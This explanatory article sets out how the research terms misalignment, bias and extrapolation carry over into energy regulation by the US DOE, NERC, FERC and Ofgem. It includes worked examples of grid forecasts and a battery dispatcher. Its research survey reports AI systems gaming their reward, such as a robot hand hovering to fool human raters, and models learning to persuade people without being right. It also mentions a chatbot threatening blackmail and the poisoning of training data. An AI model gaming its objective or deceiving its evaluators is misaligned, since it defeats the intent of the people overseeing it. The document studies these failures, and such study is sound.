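# How energy, health, aviation and finance regulators use the terms misalignment, bias and extrapolation

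## What misalignment, bias and extrapolation mean in AI research

AI researchers use the words misalignment, bias and extrapolation for ways a machine-learning system can go wrong. Such a system learns its behaviour from examples or trial and error instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Misalignment concerns the goals the system pursues. Bias usually means error that tends in one direction, but it can also mean unrepresentative data or unequal treatment of people. Extrapolation means using a system on inputs outside the range of the examples it learned from.

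Regulators in energy, health, aviation and finance now write about the same failures because the firms they oversee have begun to rely on AI systems. The US Department of Energy included all three words in one list of AI risks. Other bodies kept a word but changed its meaning, or used an existing term from their sector for the idea. A reader needs to know the research meanings to tell which of these a given document does, and those meanings are not fully settled.

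### Misalignment

The narrowest definition of misalignment in common use concerns what a system is trying to do, regardless of its skill. On the podcast AXRP in 2021, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano called a system "intent aligned" if it is trying to do what people want it to do, and misaligned if it is not. He had adopted this usage in 2017 and set it out in writing in 2018. Under this definition, a travel assistant that books the wrong train because it misread a timetable is aligned but bad at its job. If it steers its user to a more expensive train because its maker earns a commission, it is misaligned, even if it makes the booking correctly.

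A neural network, the kind of model behind most current AI, is a very large set of numbers that training adjusts, and nobody can tell what the system is "trying" to do simply by reading them. So researchers have mostly asked where a wrong aim could come from. Programmers start with an intention and write down an objective, which is a score that training pushes the system to raise. The trained system then behaves as though it had some goal of its own. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) named the problems of closing the two possible gaps between these. Outer alignment means closing the gap between the intention and the written objective, and inner alignment means closing the gap between the written objective and the trained system's goal. Strictly, the paper used "inner alignment" only for systems that search through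 possible outputs for ones that score well on an internal objective, which many trained networks do not do.

A badly written objective leads to specification gaming, which many researchers call reward hacking, in which a system scores well on the stated objective in a way that defeats the objective's purpose. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, describe a simulated robot arm that was supposed to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one. Its designers rewarded it according to the height of the red block's bottom face. Lifting and placing a block is difficult, so the arm earned the reward by flipping the red block upside down, which raised its bottom face. In a boat-racing game, designers gave a boat extra points for hitting green blocks along the course, and it went round in circles hitting the same blocks instead of finishing the race.

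The learning method worked properly in these cases. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a better learning method makes the problem worse, because it can find an intricate loophole that a weaker one would miss. Replacing the written score with human judgement does not solve the problem either. In one experiment they cite, people rated whether a simulated hand had grasped an object, and the hand learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it looked like a grasp. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) mentions a similar, more recent result, in which human feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing people that they were right without making them right more often.

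Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system learns the wrong goal even though its training objective was correct. In new conditions, the system remains competent but pursues the unintended goal. Hubinger and colleagues had imagined an agent (a program that takes actions in some environment) that is rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. It could learn to reach doors or to reach red things, and its training score would be the same either way. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated the problem in a simple video game. The agent earned 10 points for touching a coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent dodged obstacles as skilfully as before, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.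 Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced this failure.

More varied training fixes the coin agent without changing its reward, whereas the Lego arm needs a better score. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) also distinguishes the coin agent's kind of error from incompetence. In one experiment, an agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When its view of the world was turned upside down, the agent got stuck and did nothing sensible, which is an ordinary failure of ability. When the researchers instead replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent competently followed the partner and accumulated negative reward, although it could observe those rewards as they arrived. It scored much worse than it would have by getting stuck, which would have earned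 about zero.

Shah and colleagues also avoid the word "trying". They define a system as having a goal if its behaviour can be read as performing some task well, and they make no claim about any desire or representation inside it. A tester can therefore look for goal misgeneralisation from outside, by changing the conditions and observing the system's behaviour.

The two failures are harder to separate than the examples suggest. *Goal misspecification* is another name for the badly written objective, and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) equates it with a failure of outer alignment, adding that a single system can have both misspecification and misgeneralisation. The distinction is harder still to draw because Krakovna and colleagues count the choice of training environment as part of the task specification. Under that definition, the designers of the coin game misspecified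 the task by always putting the coin in the same place, and the standard example of goal misgeneralisation becomes an example of misspecification. Naming only one of the two failures in a test report therefore doesn't establish what needs to be repaired.

The definition that policymakers are most likely to meet is broader than any of these. It comes from the *International AI Safety Report*, a synthesis of research by more than 100 experts, with advice from nominees of over 30 countries. The report has no legal force and makes no policy recommendations. The 2025 edition defined misalignment as an AI's propensity to use its capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions or values, and Bengio and colleagues added "norms" in the 2026 edition. The intentions may belong to developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole, depending on context. Elsewhere in the 2026 edition,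 they explain misalignment more narrowly, as a model acquiring goals that conflict with its developers' intentions. Their example is a chatbot that told a user it could blackmail and ruin him. They call it misaligned because nobody had intended such outputs, a judgment that does not depend on whether the chatbot had a goal.

In a 2026 document, "misalignment" may therefore refer to a system's goals, or only mean that the system did something unwelcome. The wide definition also doesn't specify whose intentions count. For example, the travel assistant with the commission acts against its user's intentions but does exactly what its maker intended.

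### Bias

In statistics, bias is a quantity one can calculate. Suppose a researcher could train the same kind of model many times, each time on a fresh sample of data, and ask every copy for a prediction about the same case. Statistical bias is the distance between the average of those predictions and the true average. Variance is how widely the predictions scatter around their own average. Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat (1992), in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*, applied this division to neural networks. With f(x) for the model's prediction on input x and y for the outcome, the full formula is:

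E[(y − f(x))²] = (E[f(x)] − E[y | x])² + Var(f(x)) + Var(y | x)

A model's expected squared error equals its squared bias plus its variance plus noise. The noise is the scatter in the outcomes themselves, which no model can remove.

Take a forecast of a town's midday electricity demand on days when the temperature reaches 30 °C. True demand on such days averages 100 megawatts and has a variance of 9. An analyst trains two kinds of model four times each and treats the four forecasts as the whole range of possibilities:

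| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Four forecasts (megawatts) | 108, 110, 110, 112 | 88, 96, 104, 112 |
| Average forecast | 110 | 100 |
| Squared bias | 100 | 0 |
| Variance | 2 | 80 |
| Noise | 9 | 9 |
| Expected squared error | 111 | 89 |

Only Model A is biased, but any single copy of Model B may miss the average by as much as 12 megawatts. An analyst who knows about Model A's bias can correct it by subtracting 10 megawatts from each prediction. Reducing Model B's error requires more data or an average over several copies. Low variance alone does not make a model accurate. According to teaching notes from the University of Edinburgh, a model that ignores its inputs and always predicts the same constant has no variance but can have an enormous bias.

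Geman and colleagues argued that reducing either bias or variance tends to increase the other. A model with a rigid form tends to be wrong in a consistent way, and a model with almost no built-in form needs a huge training set before its predictions become stable. Neal (2019), in *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff*, found no such trade-off when he made neural networks wider, and asked for textbooks to be corrected. The formula still holds because it is algebra, but his result contradicts the rule of thumb that reducing one term must raise the other.

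Geman and colleagues also concluded in the 1992 paper that a machine cannot learn complex tasks unless its designers build carefully chosen biases into it, meaning assumptions about the shape of the answer. In this usage, the designer's job is to find the right bias, and a system free of bias would be useless. This tends to surprise people who know the word only from policy debates.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) connect misalignment to statistical bias in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They divide an AI system's errors into those from consistent pursuit of the wrong objective, which they treat as bias, and those from random inconsistency, which they treat as variance. Instead of retraining the model, they put the same question to one fixed model repeatedly, usually at least 30 times. Their measure is variance divided by total error, with noise assumed to be zero. On that measure, Model A above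 scores about 2% and Model B scores 100%. Across science questions, programming tasks and safety tests, the longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their errors that came from variance. In one family, larger models were steadier on easy questions and less steady on the hardest, though the second trend was noisier. They predict from these results that future failures will look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a bad goal.

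The measurements are useful, but equating bias with misalignment requires care. On the science questions, the target is the correct answer, so a model that gives the same wrong answer 30 times counts as biased. Christiano would call that model mistaken rather than misaligned. Both a misaligned system and an ignorant one would produce consistent errors.

Data bias means that the training data do not represent the conditions or the people that the system will encounter. If 95 in 100 photographs used to train a skin-cancer detector show light skin, the detector has learned little about how a tumour looks on dark skin. The formula above is not enough to detect this, because an analyst who draws both the training data and the test data from the same unbalanced collection may measure no statistical bias.

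Unfair bias means worse treatment, or worse accuracy, for some groups of people. Researchers have proposed many ways to measure it. One that suits medical screening goes by the name of equal opportunity, and it requires that people who have the condition stand the same chance of detection whichever group they belong to:

P(flagged | ill, group A) = P(flagged | ill, group B)

Suppose a test set holds 900 ill patients from group A and 100 from group B, and the detector flags 810 in group A and 70 in group B. Its overall detection rate is 88%, but the rate is 90% for group A and 70% for group B. This gap of 20 percentage points can't be seen in the overall rate.

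Equalising the detection rates does not make the detector fair in every sense. Suppose it catches 90% of ill patients and wrongly flags 10% of healthy ones in both groups, but half of group A is ill, compared with a tenth of group B. Then 90% of flagged patients in group A are ill, but only 50% in group B, so a much larger share of follow-up procedures in group B are unnecessary. As long as the illness is more common in one group, a detector that makes both kinds of mistake cannot equalise detection rates, false alarm rates and the reliability of a flag all at once. Someone has to choose which of these to equalise, and cannot do so on statistical grounds alone.

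Data bias often causes unfair bias, but either can occur without the other. A model trained on a representative record of past lending will reproduce any unfairness in those lending decisions. A training set with too few cold days will make a demand forecast less accurate without treating any group unfairly.

Bias can also be a fault in the user. Bengio and colleagues define automation bias as people's tendency to rely on automated systems without enough scrutiny. They also explain in their glossary that the "biases" in a neural network are numbers that the network learns. The 2025 edition of their report covered bias as a subject in its own right, but the 2026 edition covers only risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and leaves fairness and privacy to other assessments.

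### Extrapolation

For example, an electrical cable with a resistance of 0.1 ohms loses power as heat in proportion to the square of the current. An engineer who does not know this rule measures the loss at 0, 100, 200, 300 and 400 amps and fits the best straight line through the results. The line is loss = 4 × current − 2, with loss in kilowatts and current in hundreds of amps.

| Current (amps) | True loss (kilowatts) | Line's prediction (kilowatts) |
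|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 |
| 100 | 1 | 2 |
| 200 | 4 | 6 |
| 300 | 9 | 10 |
| 400 | 16 | 14 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 38 |

Between 0 and 400 amps, the line is off by at most 2 kilowatts. At 1,000 amps it is off by 62 kilowatts, and nothing in the five measurements indicated an error that large. If the engineer had fitted a squared curve instead, the prediction at 1,000 amps would have been exact. Accurate extrapolation depends on assuming the right shape, which is why Geman and colleagues considered built-in assumptions so important.

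With one input, the range of the data runs from the lowest value to the highest. With several inputs, the equivalent is the convex hull, the smallest region without dents that contains every training point. In two dimensions, it is the shape an elastic band takes around a set of pins. A point can lie outside the hull even if each input is within its own limits. For example, if all the high currents in a data set come from cold days, then 400 amps on a hot day lies outside the hull, although both 400 amps and hot days occur in the data. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) defines extrapolation as prediction outside this hull, and reports finding no earlier definition of the term in the machine-learning literature.

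*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) applies this definition to modern AI and argues that models with many inputs almost always extrapolate. It draws on a theorem about points scattered evenly inside a ball with d dimensions, one for each input. As d grows, a new point almost certainly falls outside the hull of the existing ones unless their number exceeds 2^(d/2) divided by d. The theorem describes a limit, so it is only a rough guide for any particular d. The threshold is about 50 examples for 20 inputs, 670,000 for 50 inputs and 11 trillion for 100 inputs. A photograph in ImageNet, a standard collection for testing image recognition, has 150,528 inputs, and the researchers had about a million photographs to train on.

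Balestriero and colleagues also checked whether test photographs are more likely to fall inside the hull once a trained network has condensed each photograph into 512 features. With 10 of those features, chosen at random, 90% of the ImageNet test photographs fell inside the hull of the training photographs. The share dropped to 26% with 20 features and 1% with 30. They concluded that the models people already use are extrapolating nearly all the time. Many of those models perform very well, so being outside the hull is a poor guide to whether a prediction will be good.

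Geman and colleagues had also argued, in 1992, that difficult perception tasks are problems of extrapolation because they have so many inputs, but they drew nearly the opposite lesson. They concluded that the neural networks of their day were largely inadequate, since methods with few built-in assumptions give unpredictable results outside their data. Three decades of working image recognition count against that pessimism, but they do not show which definition of extrapolation is the helpful one.

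Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, argued that Balestriero and colleagues had measured in the wrong space. He trained networks on two small image collections and compressed the 128 values in their last hidden layer as far as he could without losing accuracy. Eight values, sometimes four, were enough, and in this compressed space the great majority of test images lay inside the hull of the training images. He also questioned the use of the hull, since an image can lie inside it and still be far from every training image. Distance to the nearest training image better predicted whether the network classified a test image correctly.

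The two sides agree on the geometry but disagree about which coordinates matter. Bonnasse-Gahot's second finding is more practical for limiting where a model may be used, because distance to the nearest examples gives a gradual warning, while the hull gives only a yes or no. A ban on all use outside the hull would be sensible for the cable, which has a single input, but would forbid practically every use of an image classifier. Engineers who put learned models inside larger planning calculations have already faced this problem. *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (2024) treats the hull as one candidate for a "validity domain", the region in which a calculation may rely on the model, and then discusses an enlarged hull because the strict one may be too cautious for data with many dimensions.

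Other researchers have adjusted the definition in different ways. *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (2024) uses a separate term, hyperpolation, for prediction in a direction in which the training data never varied. If the engineer had taken every reading at 20 °C, a prediction for 35 °C would be hyperpolation, and no amount of data about current would help. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) deals with rare, extreme values and notes that extrapolation is often necessary even for inputs that the data could in principle have included. It also reports a result by Buriticá and Engelke that, under suitable assumptions, the relative error can be controlled beyond the observed range, up to a limit that depends on the number of observations. An analyst can then say how far outside the data a model remains usable.

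In everyday research talk, "extrapolation" is used more loosely than this and overlaps with distribution shift, which is any difference between the data a model learned from and the data it meets in use. Distribution shift can happen within the range of the original data. The errors of the engineer's line average to zero over the five measurements, but if the cable then always runs at 200 amps, in the middle of the data, every prediction is 2 kilowatts too high. If corrosion slowly raises the cable's resistance, the line goes out of date even though the currents never change. Researchers use the term "drift" for a shift that builds up after deployment.

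Distribution shift also reveals goal misgeneralisation. The coin agent appeared to work correctly until the coin was moved. A safety engineer watching for unfamiliar inputs and an alignment researcher watching for wrong goals could both study that agent, and they would use different terms for the same failure.

### From categories to controls

How an organisation categorises a risk matters because the category tends to shape the safeguards. Organisations commonly turn a risk taxonomy, a list of categories for sorting AI risks, into what Bengio and colleagues call a risk register, which gives each risk a priority, an owner and a plan for reducing it. Suppose a hospital's scan-reading software starts to miss tumours after the hospital buys a new scanner. If managers record this as distribution shift, the natural control is to monitor incoming scans and retrain the software. If they record it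 as extrapolation, the natural control is to limit which scanners may feed the software. If the new scanner is in a clinic that mainly serves one ethnic group, they may record the missed tumours as unfair bias, and somebody then has to compare detection rates between groups. Misalignment has a similar effect in the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models. The code, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), names misalignment as one possible source of "loss of control", meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Anyone who starts from that category will think first of oversight and off-switches, and will perhaps overlook failures such as a boat going round in circles.

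Sociologists of science have two ideas for what happens when a term moves between groups like these. Michel Callon described "translation" in 1986 as the work of restating other people's concerns in one's own terms so that they will cooperate. He studied three marine researchers who wanted to cultivate scallops in the bay of Saint-Brieuc, and who had to persuade local fishermen and scientific colleagues that each group's separate aims depended on the researchers' project. Translation alters people's concerns and can fail, as it did when the fishermen caught the protected scallops. Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer added "boundary objects" in 1989, after studying a zoology museum in Berkeley that relied on professional biologists, amateur collectors and trappers. These people wanted different things from an animal specimen or a map of California, but they could work together without first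 agreeing on what it was for. A boundary object keeps a loose common identity across groups and takes on a stricter meaning within each. The word "bias" can work in this way. A bank's statistician and a discrimination lawyer may both ask for a bias test, think they agree, and then run different tests.

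## The US Department of Energy: all three terms in one list

The US Department of Energy (DOE) put bias, extrapolation and misalignment into a single list of AI failures in April 2024. The list appears in *Potential Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Critical Energy Infrastructure*, which the department's Office of Cybersecurity, Energy Security, and Emergency Response (CESER) wrote with researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 had given the lead agency for each critical infrastructure sector 90 days to assess the risks of AI in that sector. DOE (2024) described the report as an interim assessment when it published a summary on 29 April. The report is advisory and places no requirements on utilities.

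### Four categories of risk

CESER identified ten broad uses of AI in energy infrastructure and four categories of risk. Three of the categories involve an attacker. In an adversarial attack, someone tampers with an AI system that a utility relies on. The trade news site Utility Dive reported one of the department's examples, in which an attacker alters training data so that a model for detecting wear in oil and gas equipment never indicates that maintenance is needed. In a hostile application, the attackers use AI themselves, for instance to guide drones in a physical attack. In a supply chain compromise, they reach the utility through the AI software it depends on. The fourth category, unintentional failure modes, consists of bias, extrapolation, misalignment and the energy use of AI.

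This scheme makes sense for a cybersecurity office, but it sorts failures by who caused them, and the cause may be hard to identify. If the wear detector never called for maintenance because the utility had only kept records of healthy equipment, it would behave exactly like the detector that the attacker sabotaged. After a pipe burst, an engineer could not tell which category the failure belonged to until someone had traced the history of the training data.

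DOE's outer categories probably came from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which sent guidance to all the lead agencies in late 2023. *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, lists the guidance's three categories: attacks using AI, attacks targeting AI systems, and failures in AI design and implementation. Most agencies told GAO they had followed the guidance. DOE's categories are very similar but add the software supply chain. The research terms appear one level below these categories, and the Livermore researchers may well have supplied them.

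### How the definitions compare with research usage

The department defines bias as "the systematic shift of a decision-making process away from its goal". The word "systematic" fits the statistical meaning of bias, which is the consistent part of a model's error. But the department measures the shift from a goal, rather than from the true value as statisticians do. Its definition therefore covers any system that consistently pursues the wrong goal, which AI researchers would call misaligned. The robot arm that flipped a Lego block instead of stacking it would count as biased, for example, because it shifted systematically away from its designers' goal. The phrase "its goal" is somewhat ambiguous, but the definition only works if it means the goal people had in mind, since the arm fully achieved the goal it had learned.

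The department attributes bias to "a mismatch between training data and real-world use". That is distribution shift, or data bias if the data were unrepresentative from the start. This cause is narrower than the definition, because a model can be systematically wrong even when its data are fine. The engineer who fitted a straight line to cable losses, for example, had sound measurements but used the wrong shape of curve. Someone following the department's account would look for unrepresentative data and find none.

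Unfair bias fits the definition only when fairness is part of the goal. For example, a model might decide which districts lose power first in a shortage, with the sole goal of keeping the total shortfall small. If it cuts off the same poor district every time because that is efficient, it has not moved away from its goal.

Of the three terms, extrapolation stays closest to its research meaning. The department warned that using AI to predict unexpected events, such as extreme weather, "can lead to unpredictable or inaccurate behavior". Extreme weather is a good example because the data contain so little of it. Whether an event is unexpected is a less reliable guide to whether a model must extrapolate. A power transformer may fail without warning on a mild day, but predicting that failure does not require extrapolation if the same conditions appear thousands of times in the data. Forecasters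 may predict a record heatwave a week ahead, and a demand model will still have to extrapolate because it has no data at those temperatures. The heatwave also creates a mismatch between training data and real-world use, so a demand forecast that is too low throughout the heatwave belongs under bias as well.

The department traces misalignment to training data or to poorly defined objectives. The second cause matches research usage well, because poorly defined objectives lead to specification gaming. The first could include goal misgeneralisation, since the game-playing agent learned to run past its coin from its training levels. But training data also cause ordinary mistakes. A model trained on mislabelled photographs may report a sound transformer as cracked without having a wrong goal. To distinguish such mistakes from goal misgeneralisation, an engineer would need Shah and colleagues'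 test of whether the system stays competent in new conditions. Without that test, the coin agent's failure could be classed as misalignment, because it came from the training data, or as bias, because those data did not match the levels the agent met later.

The fourth entry, energy use, is not a system error, since an AI model consumes electricity even when it makes every decision correctly. Energy use shares a heading with the other entries only because the strain it puts on the grid is unintended. The DHS category for failures would not have included it, since that category covers defects that make an AI system malfunction or behave in unintended ways.

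Energy use can cause the other failures, though. In *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, a white paper that Idaho National Laboratory prepared for DOE, Stewart, Yockey and colleagues (2025) point out that a data centre's electricity demand depends on its users and AI systems, and has little to do with the weather or the time of day. Demand forecasts have traditionally relied on those two inputs. As data centres take a larger share of the load, a forecasting model trained on older records will be applied to conditions that those records don't cover, even if the weather stays the same.

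### A battery before a storm

A battery can show how these failures combine. Suppose a utility owns one that holds 100 megawatt-hours (MWh). A hospital and a waterworks rely on it during power cuts and together draw 10 megawatts, so each hour of an outage uses 10 MWh. The rest of the time, the utility earns money by selling stored electricity when prices are high. It trains an AI dispatcher to run the battery and scores it on revenue:

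score = price × energy sold

On the evening before a storm, the battery is full and the price is $300 per MWh. The dispatcher sells all 100 MWh and earns $30,000. The storm then cuts the power for eight hours, during which the battery cannot recharge, and the hospital and waterworks are 80 MWh short.

The utility also has a second model, which forecasts the length of an outage from the speed of the wind. It learned from storms with gusts of 40 to 80 kilometres per hour, when outages lasted between one and three hours, and a straight line fits those records well:

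outage in hours = (gust speed − 20) ÷ 20

This storm brings gusts of 120 kilometres per hour. Extrapolating the line to that speed predicts an outage of five hours, which is three hours too short. This error understates the reserve the utility needs by 30 MWh.

Selling the whole reserve is misalignment. The utility wanted revenue only after it had protected the hospital and the waterworks, but it never put that into the score. Suppose it values each MWh of unmet demand at $10,000. A better score would be:

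score = price × energy sold − $10,000 × unmet demand in MWh

Keeping one more MWh that the hospital would need in an outage gives up $300 of revenue but saves $10,000 if the outage happens, so it is worthwhile whenever the chance of an outage is above 3%. With a storm on the way, a dispatcher that is scored this way and trusts the five-hour forecast will therefore keep 50 MWh and sell the rest.

| Dispatcher's score | Outage forecast | Reserve kept (MWh) | Revenue | Unmet demand (MWh) |
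|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue only | 5 hours (wrong) | 0 | $30,000 | 80 |
| Revenue only | 8 hours (right) | 0 | $30,000 | 80 |
| Revenue minus unmet demand | 5 hours (wrong) | 50 | $15,000 | 30 |
| Revenue minus unmet demand | 8 hours (right) | 80 | $6,000 | 0 |

A perfect forecast alone would not reduce the shortfall, because the dispatcher is scored only on revenue and has no reason to use it. Correcting the score first removes 50 MWh of the shortfall, and correcting the forecast then removes the other 30. These amounts depend on the order of the repairs, so they don't show how much of the failure was caused by misalignment and how much by extrapolation. If the utility had corrected the forecast first, it would have seen no improvement and might have concluded that the forecast was never a problem.

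Goal misgeneralisation could also leave the battery empty. Suppose the utility had used the better score from the start, but its training records contained no outages, so the penalty never applied. A dispatcher that had learned to sell whenever prices are high would have scored as well as one that had learned to sell only what the hospital could spare. The utility would have to add storms to the training data, but would not need to change the score. An investigator using the department's list could call this misalignment because the dispatcher learned the wrong goal from its training data, bias because the data did not match real use, or extrapolation because the dispatcher had not been trained on outages.

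### Remedies and their limits

The department concluded that best practices, protection for important data and models, and in some cases further research could deal with most of the risks. It also recommended human supervision. These measures are all sensible, but they work better for some entries in the list than for others. An operator who sees a battery emptying under a storm warning will probably stop the sale, so supervision is a good control for the dispatcher's misalignment. The same operator would probably approve a reserve of 50 MWh, because the five-hour forecast is the best information she has. A simple operating limit would help more with the extrapolation. The utility could keep at least 80 MWh in the battery whenever forecast gusts exceed 80 kilometres per hour, the top of the range in the training data. This rule does not require a better model, but someone has to know the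 range of the current model's training data.

GAO examined whether the agencies had matched remedies to risks in this way. It reviewed the 17 assessments, covering 16 sectors and one subsector, that nine lead agencies submitted to DHS in January 2024. It checked each assessment for six steps of a sound risk assessment.

| Step | Assessments that completed it fully (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Document the method | 15 |
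| Identify uses of AI | 17 |
| Identify potential risks, including how likely they are | 0 |
| Evaluate the level of risk | 0 |
| Identify ways to reduce risk | 16 |
| Match those ways to particular risks | 0 |

GAO did not say which findings applied to which sector, so most of them cannot be attributed to DOE. However, none of the 17 assessments, including DOE's, fully combined the likelihood of each harm with its size or fully matched remedies to risks. Seven partly matched remedies to risks, and ten did not attempt to.

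The agencies had some excuse, since the DHS guidance did not require them to estimate likelihood or match remedies to risks. They also told GAO that 90 days was too short and that they had little data on how their sectors used AI. Still, a utility reading DOE's list can learn that AI may extrapolate or be misaligned, but without likelihood estimates and matched remedies, it can't work out which risk to spend money on first.

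Stewart and colleagues start from the damage a failure could do. They suggest that a utility may need a fallback system and a manual mode for actions with serious consequences, such as automatically disconnecting a faulty line, but can allow more automation in tasks such as producing a customer's energy report. The utility can then set priorities without deciding whether a failure was bias or misalignment, though engineers would still need another way to work out what to repair afterwards.

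### What followed the assessment

DOE promised listening sessions with the industry in the summer of 2024 and an updated assessment by the end of that year, but it does not appear to have published the update. DHS accepted GAO's criticism and promised better guidance by the end of March 2025, but President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. That ended the requirement for annual assessments shortly before the second round was due.

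CESER and Livermore have continued to work on AI, mostly by building ways to test it. In April 2026 they launched a testbed called Mjölnir. According to DOE's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026), utilities and their suppliers can upload a model and attack it to see how easily someone could manipulate it or extract private data. The announcement cites the Trump administration's AI policies and does not mention the 2024 assessment. DOE's strategic plan for 2026 to 2030 includes a programme to expand the testbed and develop related tools for securing control systems.

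In July 2026, DOE released a second testbed, Stormbreaker, for large language models and agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves. DOE's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) describes two methods. In "configuration transfer", testers change a system's instructions, tools or surroundings in a controlled way and measure the effect. In "limit discovery", they make a scenario harder until the model fails. The announcement does not use the words bias, extrapolation or misalignment, but limit discovery is a practical way to study something close to extrapolation. An engineer who raised the wind speed step by step in tests of the outage forecaster would learn roughly where to stop trusting it. The method is less suited to misalignment. The revenue-only dispatcher never fails at the task it is scored on, so a tester would notice the problem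 only by measuring something else, such as the charge left in the battery.

### Grid reliability standards

Binding rules for the US grid come from two other bodies. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) drafts reliability standards, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) can make them mandatory. As of December 2026, no mandatory standard appears to have adopted bias, extrapolation or misalignment as a category of AI failure. Stewart and colleagues wrote in September 2025 that AI use in the electricity sector was not widely regulated, and they expected adoption to outpace any standards.

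The nearest existing rules are NERC's Critical Infrastructure Protection standards, which cover cybersecurity. FERC approved 11 revised versions in March 2026, but their purpose is to let utilities use virtualisation (running several simulated computers on one machine), according to its final rule in the Federal Register (2026). Soo Jin Kim, a NERC vice-president, has said that the operating environment is changing faster than the standards, according to the American Public Power Association.

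These standards can still affect an AI tool indirectly, since they control who has access to important grid computers and how a utility manages changes to them. The consultancy Ampyx Cyber sees a gap in one standard, CIP-010, under which a utility compares its systems with a recorded baseline. Its *AI Change Management for Utilities* warns that a supplier could update a model and alter its behaviour without changing that baseline. An operator might then get different recommendations from a tool that, according to the utility's records, had not changed. This is not drift, because the model has changed while the data may have stayed the same, and the three research terms in DOE's list don't describe it well either.

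Some people in the industry have suggested that CIP-004, the standard on staff access, should treat AI agents like employees who have passed a background check. A writer on the industry site Energy Central rejected the idea in February 2026. He argued that nobody can ever fully audit a large language model or be sure of having fixed a fault in it, and that AI agents should therefore never control systems that operate or monitor the main grid. He does not object to other uses of AI in grid operations. His worry is close to what researchers mean by misalignment, since it concerns whether anyone can know what an agent will do with its access. The argument is weaker for a small forecasting model with few inputs, which engineers can test much more thoroughly.

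Regulators have moved fastest on AI's demand for electricity. Supply and demand on a grid must match from moment to moment, so a very large customer that suddenly disconnects can destabilise it. In May 2026, ReliabilityFirst, one of the regional bodies that oversee compliance with NERC standards, told companies about a NERC alert with seven actions they must take on "computational loads" (*RF Compliance Program Update Letter*, 2026). NERC had seen large loads drop away and power levels oscillate within seconds, too fast for operators to respond. In July, FERC ordered NERC to file mandatory standards for such loads (Patel, *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*, 2026).

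NERC's definition of the sites concerned covers buildings that mainly house computing equipment for AI training and deployment, cryptocurrency mining or other data centre work, according to a compliance presentation by the grid operator PJM (2026). It treats these uses alike, whether or not a model being trained is misaligned. The draft standards would apply to computational loads of at least 50 megawatts that connect at 100 kilovolts or more (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC sent its proposal to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). If FERC approves it, utilities and data centres will have enforceable duties concerning AI's energy use, which is the only entry in DOE's list that does not describe an AI system making a mistake.

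## Ofgem: the same sector sorted by consumer outcomes

Ofgem, the energy regulator for England, Scotland and Wales, sorts AI risks by what happens to consumers, whereas the US Department of Energy sorted them by who or what caused the failure. Ofgem licenses the companies that supply and transport gas and electricity, and its main legal objective is to protect the interests of present and future energy consumers. Its guidance asks companies to use AI in ways that are safe, secure, fair and environmentally sustainable. Bias falls mostly under fairness. The guidance does not use the words "misalignment" or "extrapolation", but it covers parts of both ideas in engineering terms.

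### Five principles become four outcomes

In December 2024, Ofgem published draft guidance that rearranged the UK government's five principles for AI in every sector of the economy. Ofgem argued in its *AI in the energy sector guidance consultation* that some of the principles are outcomes, while others are part of an outcome or a means of achieving one.

| Government principle | Its place in Ofgem's scheme |
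|---|---|
| Safety, security and robustness | Safety and security are separate outcomes; robustness helps to deliver both |
| Transparency and explainability | Part of fairness, and a help towards safety and security |
| Fairness | An outcome |
| Accountability and governance | A means to safe, secure and fair outcomes |
| Contestability and redress | A way for people to contest harmful outcomes |

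Environmental sustainability, the fourth outcome, matches none of the five principles. Ofgem probably added it because its legal objective includes supporting the government's target of net zero emissions by 2050, and because data centres use so much electricity. The other three outcomes retain all five principles in some form.

Separating outcomes from means makes sense for a body that protects consumers. A supplier might keep perfect records of how its chatbot came to give wrong advice about a tariff, but the customer would still have had the wrong advice. The scheme is less helpful to an engineer, who can't tell from the category what to repair. Ofgem's example of an AI safety failure is a power cut, so the battery that sold its reserve before a storm would clearly come under safety, whether the cause was a badly written score, a wrong forecast or a goal the dispatcher had learned in calm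 weather.

### Energy UK's objection

The consultation ran until 7 February 2025. Energy UK, a trade association whose members supply over 95% of the energy for 28 million homes, supported the principles-based approach but thought the draft looked more prescriptive than Ofgem seemed to intend. In *Artificial intelligence (AI) in the energy sector guidance* (2025), Energy UK warned that the draft implied a particular way of running a firm and managing risk. It asked for softer wording, such as "could be" instead of "should be", and quoted two passages as examples. Ofgem changed both passages in the first edition, *Ethical AI use in the energy sector* (2025), published that May.

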